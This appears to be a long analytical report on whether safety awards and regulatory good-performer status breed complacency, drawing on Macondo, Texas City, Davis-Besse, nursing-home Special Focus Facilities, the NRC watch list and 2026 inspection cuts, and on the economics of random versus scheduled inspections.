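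The executives' visit is the closest connection between the praise and the disaster. Hopkins notes in *Management Walk-Arounds* that all four visitors had worked as drilling engineers or rig managers. He thinks they would almost certainly have recognised the warning signs if they had paid attention to the well. They had come to emphasise safety, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that they concentrated on personal injuries, including one on another rig. Hopkins is judging with hindsight, and experienced members of the crew saw the same signs and misread them. But if he is right, the celebration did harm by drawing the visitors' attention away from the well.

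Some of Transocean's leaders did not think safety was under control. The company's president wrote in September 2009 that its leading indicators had "nothing to do with actually preventing accidents". By October, four of its workers had died that year and it was missing all five safety targets. BP and Transocean had mainly been measuring and rewarding the wrong thing for years. Good injury figures may also have made some managers complacent, but nobody recorded how safe they thought the rig was or whether an award had changed their minds.

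### Texas City

BP had made much the same mistake at its Texas City refinery, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's own group chief executive had commended the refinery for its "best year ever" for safety in 2004 because few workers had suffered recordable injuries. Shortly before the explosion, contract workers had returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating their injury record.

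The refinery's managers had meanwhile left serious problems uncorrected. Audits, equipment reviews and accident investigations in 2004 all identified major weaknesses in process safety. According to the Board's 2007 report on the refinery, accidents there also killed three people in 2004. The injury rate counts a death the same as any other injury, so the refinery could record its lowest rate in a year when workers died.

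An independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined all five of BP's American refineries after the explosion. It concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, which created a false sense of confidence. This was complacency in the strict sense, at least among senior managers, but the panel blamed it on the company's reliance on a misleading measure and its poor understanding of process safety, not on praise.

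People at the refinery were much less confident. According to the Board's 2007 report, consultants who surveyed the staff shortly before the explosion found them exceptionally afraid of a catastrophic accident. Praise therefore doesn't seem to have lulled everyone at the site. Managers also had the audits, so at least some of them knew about the faults. The evidence better supports the explanation that safety was judged by the wrong measure, which then gave people further from the equipment a reason to feel safe.

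Two refineries that won the same national award in 2010 help separate the explanations. The refiners' trade association judged entrants only on records of injuries, illnesses and deaths. CITGO's refinery in Corpus Christi won for its performance in 2009, despite a major fire and a release of toxic hydrofluoric acid that year. The fire happened before the award, so the award cannot have caused it.

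Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a trade association's safety award a few weeks before an explosion killed seven workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that a heat exchanger almost 40 years old had burst, that staff had come to treat hazardous leaks as normal, and that repeated hazard studies had failed to control the danger. Such habits take much longer than a few weeks to develop, so they predated the award. The association has since added process safety data to its criteria, which suggests that it saw a problem with how it had measured safety.

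### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, came close to a serious accident. In March 2002, workers found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

No regulator had given Davis-Besse a prize. Its results were green, the colour for the least concern, under the system the NRC had used to assess reactors since 2000. Green means that a plant needs no more than the standard amount of inspection, so it is weaker recognition than an award. The industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), also grades plants but keeps the grades confidential. Claims about Davis-Besse's INPO grade deserve little weight because outsiders can't easily check them.

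The corrosion probably took at least four years, so it began before the NRC gave the plant its first green results. Staff had found boric acid on the lid during earlier shutdowns but had not removed all of it. Filters in the reactor building also kept clogging with boric acid and rust. The owner, FirstEnergy, later concluded that managers had put production first and done the minimum that regulations required. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about their inspections of the lid, which suggests that those employees suspected something was wrong.

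In a 2004 audit, GAO found that the NRC carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions about the plant's condition because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. NRC inspectors knew of some signs of leakage and corrosion but did not recognise how important they were.

Davis-Besse therefore supports both explanations. The green results came from a system that had failed to measure the condition of the lid. A good reputation also reduced vigilance, although GAO's evidence for this concerns the NRC rather than the plant. Over-confidence may have played a part at the plant, as in the early stages of decline that INSAG describes, but there is better evidence of production pressure and concealment. Regulators should probably consider whether recognition makes their own inspectors complacent, as well as the company.

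### Why these accidents cannot give a rate

Investigators studied Davis-Besse's lid so closely because it was damaged. The Chemical Safety Board's list of sites with low injury rates and poor process safety also comes from sites that had accidents, because those are what the Board investigates. Neither example can show how often a site with a good record has a disaster, or whether sites with poor records have them more often.

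Many praised operators had no such accident. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) gave its district awards for 2008 to 14 companies, and only two, BP and Transocean, were responsible for the well and the rig in the Macondo disaster. The MMS's *Safety Award For Excellence* lists national winners back to 1983, including Exxon, Mobil, Conoco and Shell. Bud's Offshore Energy says the industry drilled 25,000 wells in US federal waters in the 25 years before Macondo without a death from loss of well control. It also says award winners went on to be top performers, but gives no supporting figures.

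Large companies can win more awards and have more accidents simply because they operate more platforms and wells, often across several districts. BP, for example, produced more oil than any other offshore operator in the United States in 2008 and 2009. Counts of awards and accidents by company would therefore tend to rise together even if awards had no effect.

A small example shows how many award winners would have accidents by chance. Take 1,000 sites, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major accident every year, so that about ten accidents happen in a decade. Each year a trade association draws 100 sites by lot and gives them safety awards, which change nothing about how anyone works. The chance that a site has won no award in the past ten years is

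0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

so at any time about 650 sites have won at least one. They will have six or seven of the ten accidents. A journalist could write six accurate stories about disasters at award-winning sites, and a reader would naturally suspect that the awards had done harm.

The next table shows what would happen if sites that won an award in the past ten years were safer or more dangerous than other sites.

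| Yearly accident risk at the 650 award sites | Their accidents in ten years | Accidents at the other 350 sites | Share of accidents at award sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in 1,000 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 65% |
| 1.5 in 1,000 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 74% |

Because 65 percent of all sites have an award, award winners would have nearly half of the accidents even if they were twice as safe as everyone else. Their share of accidents is informative only when compared with that 65 percent. A share of 48 percent would suggest that award winners are safer than other sites, and a share of 74 percent would suggest that they are more dangerous.

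Chance also makes the share of accidents at award-winning sites unreliable when there are few accidents. If awards have no effect and ten accidents occur, anywhere from four to nine could easily happen at those sites.

An accident soon after an award can easily be a coincidence. If a site wins an award every spring, about one in twelve of its accidents would fall within a month of winning even if the award made no difference. If a site celebrates a safety milestone once a month, about 3 percent of its accidents would happen on the day of a celebration by chance. It is striking that BP had accidents on celebration days at both Texas City and Macondo, but people remember such coincidences and forget the many celebrations that weren't followed by an accident.

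Researchers could learn more from the same accidents by also studying sites that had none. For each refinery explosion, they could pick several refineries of similar size and age that were operating normally that day, and check which of them had won an award in the previous ten years. If awards were more common at the refineries that exploded, researchers could use inspection and maintenance records from before and after each award to check whether maintenance had become worse after the award or had been just as poor when the judges chose the winner.

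## What happens when a status is lost and then regained?

An organisation can lose its good standing after a death or a bad inspection and later regain it. Its managers might be more careful afterwards, having learned that they can lose it, or they might make an effort only until the regulator restores it. Few researchers have followed organisations through this cycle. Most of the evidence concerns organisations that a regulator listed as poor performers and later removed from the list.

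A Star site that OSHA removes from VPP goes from favoured to ordinary treatment, and may then go years without an inspection. A nursing home on a list of poor performers gets worse than ordinary treatment, with more inspections and heavier penalties. It also tends to have deeper problems, since it may never have had enough staff, whereas a former Star site presumably once had a working safety system.

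Regaining an honour is similar to leaving a list of poor performers, because in both cases the regulator publicly accepts that performance is good enough and reduces its scrutiny. These lists can therefore provide evidence on whether improvements last once scrutiny falls. They are much weaker evidence on whether a good organisation that lost an honour would work harder to get it back.

### Nursing homes that graduate

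The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs America's largest public health insurance schemes, has a Special Focus Facility programme for the nursing homes with the worst inspection records. The programme has had 88 places since 2014. CMS names five candidates for each place, and when a place opens, the state's inspection agency picks a candidate, subject to CMS's approval.

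Under *Revisions to the Special Focus Facility (SFF) Program*, a CMS memo (2026), inspectors visit a nursing home in the program at least once every six months, about twice as often as they visit other homes, and penalties must increase if serious problems continue. CMS also replaces the home's star rating on its public website with a warning icon.

A home leaves the programme, or "graduates", after two standard inspections in a row without a serious deficiency, provided that inspections prompted by complaints don't find one either. CMS grades deficiencies by letter from A, the least serious, and in a health inspection F or above counts as serious. The grades for actual harm begin at G, so a deficiency can count as serious without having harmed anyone.

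An earlier GAO review found that most homes improved while in the programme. Some improvement would happen by chance alone, because homes enter after unusually bad inspections.

For many homes the improvement did not last. The HHS Inspector General's *CMS’s Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes Has Not Yielded Lasting Improvements* (2025) covers 495 homes that graduated between 2013 and 2022. Within three years, 318 of them (64 percent) had another serious deficiency. At 38 percent of those 318, or about a quarter of all graduates, inspectors found immediate jeopardy, meaning a failure that had caused or was likely to cause serious harm or death.

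The true relapse rate may be higher, because some graduates had been out of the programme for less than three years and CMS suspended most inspections for several months in 2020 during the pandemic. State agencies put 17 graduates back in the programme, six of them within two years, and one home went through it three times between 2017 and 2022. Other graduates may have fallen back among the worst homes in their states without being readmitted, since there are five candidates for every place.

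### How much relapse luck can explain

Two clean inspections can make a home look better than it is. Suppose that every inspection of a home has a 30 percent chance of finding a serious deficiency, before, during and after its time in the programme. If s is the chance of a clean inspection, the average number of inspections needed to get r clean ones in a row is

(s^(−r) − 1) / (1 − s)

With s = 0.7 and r = 2, this is about 3.5 inspections, or 21 months at one every six months. In most states, homes took less than two years on average to graduate, according to HHS OIG's *Special Focus Facility Program Nursing Homes, 2013–2022*. After graduation, the home goes back to roughly one inspection a year. The chance that at least one of the next three finds a serious deficiency is

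1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 0.66

A home that never changed would therefore graduate in under two years and then have a 66 percent chance of counting as a relapse, close to the 64 percent that HHS OIG found.

The 30 percent is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out complaint inspections. But it shows that nearly two-thirds of homes could relapse even if no one became less careful after graduating. If vigilance faded, the yearly rate of serious deficiencies should rise with time since graduation. HHS OIG reports that about a third of graduates had a serious deficiency in each of the three years. This could mean that the yearly share stayed at about a third, in which case many homes had probably never improved much, or that the same third failed every year, in which case those homes were already in trouble in the first year.

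Some managers may still have relaxed. One state agency told HHS OIG that a home's leaders may pull back on improvements after graduation. Another said that some homes prioritize getting off the list quickly over making lasting changes. Both remarks fit an incentive effect better than complacency, because neither suggests that managers thought their homes had become safe.

Owners have a financial reason to cut nursing care after graduation. Three years after graduation, homes that had kept their improvements provided 3.87 hours of nursing care per resident per day, compared with 3.56 hours at homes that had relapsed. For a home with 100 residents, the difference is about 11,300 hours a year, or about $340,000 at an assumed $30 an hour. The median fine for homes that CMS fined during the programme was $9,750. An owner who hired nurses to pass two inspections could save far more than the median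 fine by letting them go afterwards.

However, low staffing may be a result of relapse as well as a cause, for example if nurses leave a failing home. The owner may also matter more than anything that happens at graduation. Seven owners had at least a tenth of their homes in the programme at some time between 2015 and 2022, compared with about 4 percent of homes across all owners. If a company's staffing policy caused a home's problems, that policy may well still be in force after the home graduates.

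HHS OIG wants CMS to rely less on fines and more on remedies that change how a home works, such as a plan of correction that the regulator dictates. The evidence for this is limited, because homes received fines much more often than such plans, whether or not they relapsed. One state signs detailed improvement agreements with poorly performing homes, and nearly all the homes in its programme kept their improvements after graduating. This is encouraging, but the state may differ from others in ways besides these agreements.

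### Monitoring after graduation

In October 2022 CMS changed the programme to reduce what it calls "yo-yo" noncompliance. A home can no longer graduate if any inspection finds more than 12 deficiencies, even minor ones. If two inspections find immediate jeopardy, CMS considers expelling the home from the public insurance schemes. It also now monitors graduates for three years and may impose heavier penalties, including expulsion, on those that do badly.

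Monitoring makes the first three years after graduation a kind of probation. But the threat of losing public funding works only if owners expect CMS to carry it out, and CMS has been reluctant to do so because residents would have to move, sometimes far from their families. Only 13 percent of the homes that left the programme between 2013 and 2022 closed or lost their public funding.

There seems to be no published evaluation of whether the monitoring prevents relapse. HHS OIG's data end in 2022. CMS agreed to HHS OIG's recommendation that it assess its tougher penalties for graduates, but HHS OIG still lists the recommendation as open and expects an update in January 2027. CMS rejected the recommendations on non-financial remedies and ownership, and HHS OIG closed both in 2026 as unimplemented.

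CMS has also changed how states choose between similar candidate homes for the programme. In its 2022 revision, CMS told states to consider staffing, but it now tells them to consider how often residents fall. Falls measure harm directly, but staffing may be a better early warning because an owner can cut a shift months before anyone gets hurt.

### Dresden and the watch list

The NRC once kept a similar watch list of nuclear plants. From 1986, its senior managers met twice a year to discuss plants whose performance was declining, and they listed those that concerned them most. Listed plants were likely to get more inspections and a good deal of public attention.

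The NRC put Dresden, a plant in Illinois, on the list in June 1987 and removed it in December 1988, after its performance had improved. Performance then declined, and the NRC put the plant back on the list in January 1992. This time it also set up a special team to visit the plant and check its progress, as NRC's *Dresden Oversight Team Site Visit, June 23-25, 1992* (1992) describes.

Nearly five years later, the plant still had serious problems. In a letter to its owner, Commonwealth Edison, the NRC (1996) called its safety performance "cyclic". A large inspection team had found improvements in every area it examined, but also significant weaknesses in several. Some past repairs had not worked, so the same faults kept coming back. The NRC attributed many of the deficiencies partly to company and site managers who, until recently, had not fully focused on problems that had been evident for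 years. It didn't say whether this was because they thought the plant was safe or because they had other priorities.

By January 1998 Dresden was performing well enough to leave the list, but the NRC kept it on. The NRC (1998) pointed to cyclical performance across Commonwealth Edison's plants and questioned whether the company could maintain Dresden's performance while improving the others. Zion, another Commonwealth Edison plant, had been on the list from January 1991 to January 1993 and returned in January 1997.

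Only four of the 13 reactors on the list in January 1998 had been on it before, the two at Dresden and the two at Zion. The same company owned all four, which suggests a cause other than complacency. A company with too few good engineers will probably send them to whichever plant is in trouble, and the plant they leave may get worse.

The NRC (1998) removed Dresden from the list for the second time in July 1998. The NRC (1999) then found the plant's performance still acceptable in a review that ran until January 1999. After the first removal, about three years passed before a relapse led to relisting, so a review ending six months after the second removal is too early to show whether the second stay on the list, of six and a half years, had a more lasting effect than the first.

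GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) criticised the NRC for listing plants too late and for trusting their owners' promises. The NRC listed Salem, in New Jersey, only after its owner had shut it down. It never listed Cooper, in Nebraska, although that plant's owner shut it down for safety reasons in 1994. The NRC let Cooper restart, relying on the plant's plans and on NRC monitoring of its progress. Performance improved for several months and then quickly declined, and an NRC audit found that managers had not corrected many of the problems they had promised to fix. Cooper's relapse may therefore have little to do with vigilance fading after the restart.

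Promises of improvement can also make a regulator complacent. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the NRC's Inspector General found that new programmes and reorganisations had "lulled the NRC staff" into giving the plant too much time. In 1993 workers there tried about 30 times over 74 days to fix a steam leak while the reactor kept running. The NRC later fined the plant $237,500, which was less than its own estimate of the cost of a one-day shutdown.

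Researchers could use the list's inconsistency to find matched controls. The consulting firm Arthur Andersen told the NRC that ten unlisted plants had performance indicators similar to those of plants on the list. If those ten improved and declined in the same way as the listed plants, Dresden's relapse would be weaker evidence that leaving the list did any harm.

### What polluters will pay to leave a bad status

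The EPA designates some plants that break clean-air rules as high priority violators, and inspects and fines them more heavily than other violators. In an early draft of their study, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2019) describe a Texas oil refinery that became a high priority violator in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. The next year the refinery had a minor release similar to several earlier ones, but the fine was twice as high. The refinery left the status in 2013, after two investments that included better equipment for monitoring emissions.

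The researchers used data from 2007 to 2013 on nearly all American plants in highly polluting industries. In their model, a plant decides each quarter whether to invest in reducing pollution, weighing the cost against the inspections, fines and violator status it expects if it doesn't. Because enforcement varied between regions and industries, they could estimate these costs from differences in how often plants invested.

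The draft estimates that being a high priority violator costs the average plant as much as a fine of $10,900 a quarter, on top of any actual fines and inspections. Damage to the plant's reputation may explain some of this. An investment to cut pollution costs as much as a $480,000 fine, and the status alone would take 11 years to cost that much. Plants that invest must therefore also want to avoid fines and inspections, or have an unusually cheap way to cut pollution.

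*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020, published version) estimates what would happen if EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. To prevent that rise, regulators would have to impose 519 percent more in fines. These are predictions from a model, but they support Harrington's idea that the threat of closer scrutiny can replace a large amount in fines. They don't show how often plants relapse after leaving the status.

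Whether an improvement lasts may depend on how the organisation achieved it. The refinery's new monitoring equipment will probably stay in place when inspectors come less often, but a nursing home can cut its night staffing the week after it graduates. A chemical plant that regains its status by replacing corroded relief valves is probably less likely to relapse quickly than one that regains it by checking its old valves more often.

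### Drug makers after a serious error

Organisations can also improve and slip back without a regulator's list. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) develops a theory of such cycles from NASA's loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, then tests it on pharmaceutical firms that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. A serious error pushed firms towards safety and away from other aims, such as innovation. This focus on safety weakened over time, and the activities that replaced it led to further errors.

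One of the researchers says in Avnet's *Never Again…* that the sample contained 146 companies, a third of which had a serious drug error during the period. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents and tested their drugs more. Because the researchers studied firms' behavior as well as their errors, regression to the mean is a less likely explanation than it is for injury rates.

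Complacency would produce the fading effect, since managers may worry less as an error recedes into the past. But managers may also have returned to developing new products because drug companies need them, while fully aware of the risks. A company that tested far more than usual after a scandal could also cut back somewhat without becoming careless. According to UT News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, the research shows that organisations "across all industries" go through such cycles, but the statistical test covered only one industry.

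Losing a good status might affect managers in the same way as a serious error, but less strongly. If so, they would be most careful soon after the loss and relax over the following years, whether or not they regained the status. A researcher who saw a site's safety performance decline after it returned to VPP might blame the return, although the same decline could have happened without it.

### Quick or slow return

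The schemes differ in how they let an organisation return and how long that takes:

| Status | Main condition for return | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Special Focus Facility | Two acceptable standard inspections in a row | Under two years on average in most states |
| NRC watch list | Senior managers' judgement | At Dresden, 18 months the first time and six and a half years the second |
| High priority violator | At the Texas refinery, investment in pollution control | About two years |
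| VPP | Meeting the entry rules again | At least five years after an upheld wilful violation |

The five years for VPP come from OSHA's entry rules. The injury limits in those rules can also make a site wait. For example, a large site might normally have an injury rate of 2.0, in an industry that averages 3.0, but have one year at 9.0. Its three-year average would rise to 4.3 and stay above 3.0 until that year dropped out of the calculation three years later.

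In Harrington's model, an easy return encourages demoted firms to improve but makes demotion less of a threat, and Cason and Gangadharan's experiment showed weak signs of both effects. A return rule also has to distinguish organisations that have improved from those that were lucky. The formula used earlier shows how long two kinds of nursing home would take to graduate, on average, if inspectors came every six months:

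| Chance of a serious deficiency at each inspection | Two clean inspections in a row | Four clean inspections in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (home that has improved) | 14 months | 31 months |
| 50% (home that has not) | 3 years | 15 years |

If the rule requires two clean inspections, a home that hasn't improved can expect to get out by luck after three years. Requiring four would make this much harder, but would keep an improved home in the programme for an extra 17 months. It would also keep other poor homes out, because the programme has only 88 places. Monitoring after graduation is a compromise that frees the home's place while the regulator continues to collect evidence.

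No field study seems to compare relapse after quick and slow returns. HHS OIG's individual cases don't show whether the speed of return matters. An Ohio home spent 20 months in the programme and then had 25 serious deficiencies in the three years after graduation. A California home spent less than a year there and then had 18. Even a comparison of all 495 graduates could mislead, because homes that take longer to graduate probably started with worse problems.

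CMS's limit of 12 deficiencies could provide a better test. A home with 12 minor deficiencies and no serious ones can graduate, while a home with 13 minor ones has to stay longer, although the two are probably very similar. Researchers could compare how such homes do in later years. They would first need to check that inspectors hadn't been reluctant to record a thirteenth deficiency.

No one seems to have shown that losing a good status improves later conduct, either. Students in the laboratory complied more after demotion, but demoted students faced much harsher treatment than a former Star site does. The eBay sellers described earlier did worse after their first negative feedback, so a damaged reputation may also make people give up.

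OSHA could learn more by comparing the sites it removes from VPP with similar sites that stay. But a removed site loses its flag and its exemption at about the same time, so any improvement could be due to embarrassment or to the prospect of an inspection.

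## What do regulators do to keep good performers alert?

The threat of losing a status works only if somebody notices when the holder's safety performance declines. Regulators therefore need ways to keep checking organisations they have praised, preferably without spending as much on them as on poor performers. Researchers have properly tested few of these methods, and rarely at sites that had already earned recognition.

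### A minimum for every plant

Unlike Ofsted or OSHA, the NRC has never exempted its best performers from routine inspection. Its Reactor Oversight Process, in use since 2000, sorts reactors into five columns using inspection findings and performance indicators such as unplanned shutdowns. Under the NRC's *Action Matrix*, a reactor in the best column still gets baseline inspection. For reactors in the worse columns, the agency adds inspections and meetings with managers, and it can ultimately order a shutdown. In the terms of Harrington's model, the NRC inspects the good group less often than the bad one, but often enough that no plant can expect to be left alone.

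The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, whatever its rating, and sends specialists from its regional offices to examine subjects such as engineering and radiation protection. Operators have to look for faults too, and the IAEA advisory group wants regulators to make sure that operators assess themselves critically.

Davis-Besse received this minimum of inspection and still came close to disaster. In April 2002, a month after workers found the hole in the reactor lid, the NRC held a public meeting near the plant to present its assessment of the previous year. It had rated Davis-Besse among the top plants in the country, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a frequent critic of the NRC. A minimum of inspection guarantees a visit, but whether the visit exposes a decline depends on what the inspectors examine and how seriously they take what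 they find.

### The cuts of 2026

The NRC has now reduced this minimum considerably. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, set out the agency staff's proposal, with these estimates for a typical site:

| Inspection area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
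| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Correcting problems, checking indicators, following up events | 327 | 165 | −49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

The Commission approved the plan with some changes in March 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The staff had wanted to drop the regular team inspection of how well a plant finds and corrects its own faults. The Commission kept it, but with a smaller team and only every three years. The staff had also proposed a main engineering inspection every year, which the Commission reduced to once every three years.

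Obadina and Siwy estimate in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* that the first change will add 35 inspection hours a year and the second will remove about 117. If the staff's other estimates hold, a typical site will get about 1,160 hours a year, 42 percent less than before. Crowell notes in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that the figure peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012, so the new minimum is about half that peak.

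The inspection cuts apply to the whole industry, so they are rather like giving every plant good-performer status at once. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) presents them as recognition of 25 years of safe operation. Performance was not the only reason for the cuts, because Congress and the president had also told the agency to make inspection less burdensome.

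Performance has improved substantially. King reports that events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60 percent over 25 years. Since 2020, unplanned shutdowns have occurred at about half the rate of the system's first five years. The average annual number of inspection findings above the lowest level of significance was about 70 percent lower after 2015 than before.

However, the improvement happened while inspectors were spending about 2,000 hours a year or more at each site. If inspection contributed to it, cutting inspection could undo some of the gain. King attributes much of the fall in significant findings to modifications that made plants better able to withstand equipment failures. Those modifications will stay in place when inspectors leave, but they will still need maintenance. The figures also describe the industry as a whole, so they can hide a decline at an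 individual plant.

King's staff also looked at how many findings each procedure produced per hour of inspection. This is a reasonable way to identify wasted effort, but it can mislead, because an inspection that deterred every lapse would find nothing. Marzano (2026) says in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* that findings from engineering inspections are mostly of very low significance because inspectors are looking for equipment that is close to failing but hasn't failed yet. He says recent inspections found inadequate preventive maintenance and weak programmes for managing ageing equipment.

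One of the smaller cuts reduces the time inspectors spend on boric acid corrosion, which nearly caused an accident at Davis-Besse. King justifies the cut by citing the industry's performance and a survey. Plant operators may well have learned to control the corrosion since 2002, but inspectors will have less opportunity to notice if those controls lapse.

The NRC has also raised the threshold for reporting a finding publicly. To qualify, a fault in a safety system will generally have to make equipment inoperable or unavailable, or otherwise actually affect the system's performance. A smaller loss of safety margin counts as minor, so inspectors normally won't document it as a finding, though the plant must still correct it. The number of published findings will therefore probably fall even if plant conditions stay the same. Crowell cites a dissenting staff view that this change, combined with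 dropping the problem-correction inspection, could let performance issues go unnoticed until they become more serious. The Commission's decision to keep that inspection addresses part of the concern.

*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* argues that better performance and lower risk justify less oversight, and that the NRC can restore inspections if safety declines significantly. But King's own list of drawbacks includes a possible delay in detecting early signs of decline. Restoring inspections after a visible decline may be too late for process safety, where the first obvious sign can be an accident.

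The agency aims to assess the changes by December 2028. It will review the new engineering inspections after 24 months, when only about two-thirds of sites will have had one if the agency spreads them evenly over three years. Crowell wanted the staff to say by the end of 2026 which indicators would show that the cuts had done harm. Naming them in advance would make it harder to explain away bad results.

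Resident inspectors will take over some of the specialists' work, which makes sense only if there are enough residents. The NRC reports that seven resident offices fell below 90 percent staffing in 2025, though this was better than in previous years.

Security inspection is changing in a similar way. In April 2026 the Commission approved a programme that uses about half the previous resources, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). The agency currently stages mock attacks to test each plant's guards. By 2028 the plants will lead these drills while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that Congress required independent tests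 after the September 2001 attacks. A plant that runs its own drill might unintentionally avoid the kind of attack it is least prepared for.

### Visits nobody expects

The best evidence that routine inspection makes workplaces safer comes from California, where the state regulator chose some workplaces in hazardous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. It tracked how injuries changed over time in each group, according to the Department of Labor's review of the study.

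Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no damage to sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. Because the regulator had chosen the workplaces at random, neither regression to the mean nor unusually ambitious managers should explain the lower injuries and costs.

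These were ordinary workplaces without safety recognition. An inspection might do less good at a Star site if there are fewer hazards to find, or more if staff have overlooked the same hazards for years. The comparison also does not measure any deterrent effect on uninspected workplaces.

Hospitals provide evidence on what happens during inspections. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, makes unannounced visits every 18 to 36 months, usually lasting a week. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during these weeks with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. The study used Medicare records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, according to *Lower Mortality During TJC Surveys*.

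During inspection weeks, 7.03 percent of patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 7.21 percent in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The effect was larger at major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41 to 5.93 percent. The adjusted difference there was 0.38 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the true effect could be very small or about twice the estimate.

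Admissions and length of stay did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that hospitals simply turned difficult patients away. Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* notes that the researchers suggest staff paid closer attention under observation, but could not identify which behaviour had changed. If the researchers are right, accredited hospitals can provide slightly safer care than they do in an ordinary week. Staff may be unable to keep up the extra effort for a whole year, so the difference need not mean that they are complacent the rest of the time.

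In the California study, workplaces became safer after a visit, perhaps because inspectors made managers fix hazards that then stayed fixed, but in the hospital study the improvement disappeared once the inspectors had left. A chemical plant would probably respond in both ways. A valve replaced after an inspection will stay in place, but a supervisor who reads every work permit carefully in front of an inspector may go back to skimming them the following week.

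### Random visits or fixed dates

An unannounced visit can be fairly predictable if it always comes about three years after the last one. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2020), Felipe Varas, Iván Marinovic and Andrzej Skrzypacz worked out when a regulator should fix the date of an inspection and when it should leave the date to chance. In their model, a firm's quality changes over time and depends on its effort, and the firm cares about its reputation. Inspections are costly, but they give the firm a reason to keep making an effort and show the regulator how good the firm currently is.

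Suppose a manager saves $1,000 a month by skipping valve tests, would lose $60,000 if an inspector found out, and can put everything right in two months. If the inspector comes exactly every 36 months, she can skip tests for 34 months, catch up in the last two and save $34,000 without being caught. If the inspector instead has a 1 in 36 chance of coming each month, the average number of inspections stays the same, but skipping the tests brings an expected loss of about $1,667 a month to save $1,000. She then does better to keep testing, however recently she was inspected.

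Random timing keeps the regulator less well informed. With the fixed schedule, the regulator's information is never more than three years old. With a 1 in 36 chance of inspection each month, about 13 percent of the gaps between inspections are longer than six years. Another 16 percent are six months or shorter, and after such a short gap the inspector will probably learn little new.

Varas and colleagues find that random inspections at a constant rate are best when the main problem is that the firm may be tempted to relax. Reviews at fixed times are better when the firm would make an effort anyway and the regulator mainly wants up-to-date information. When both concerns matter, the best policy can combine the two, for instance by leaving the firm alone for a while after an inspection and then visiting at random.

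A pause in inspections is less risky when neglect takes a long time to undo. A plant that lets its pipes corrode during a year without inspections can't easily hide the damage when inspectors return, but it might be able to fix missing paperwork in an afternoon.

The choice between random and fixed inspection dates also depends on why a recognised organisation has become less careful. Random timing should deter a manager who knows her valves need attention and is gambling on not being inspected, but it won't affect one who sincerely believes they are fine. That manager needs an inspector to show her the problem, and a fixed date limits how long she waits for a visit. Since a regulator usually can't tell the two apart, it seems sensible to set a maximum gap between visits and add some random ones. VPP's reviews are arranged in advance, so they provide only the maximum gap.

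### Status that has to be earned again

A regulator can also make recognition depend on recent evidence. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency runs an Earned Recognition scheme for companies that operate lorries, buses and coaches. Members let the agency monitor their performance through approved computer systems, and in return its officers are less likely to stop their vehicles at the roadside.

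The systems report every four weeks on targets for maintenance and drivers' hours, including whether vehicles had their safety inspections on time and passed their annual tests at the first attempt. If a company misses certain targets, the agency gets an alert and works with it to correct the problem. Independent auditors also check members every two years. A company can lose its place if it doesn't correct its failings or if a traffic commissioner takes regulatory action against it.

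These are mostly leading indicators, a considerable advantage over VPP's reliance on injury rates. The agency should learn within weeks if a haulage firm starts putting off brake inspections, whereas a Star site that put off valve tests might not be visited for three to five years. But the data come from the company's own records, and a mechanic can record an inspection on time without looking closely at the brakes. Regulators still need roadside checks and audits to verify the records.

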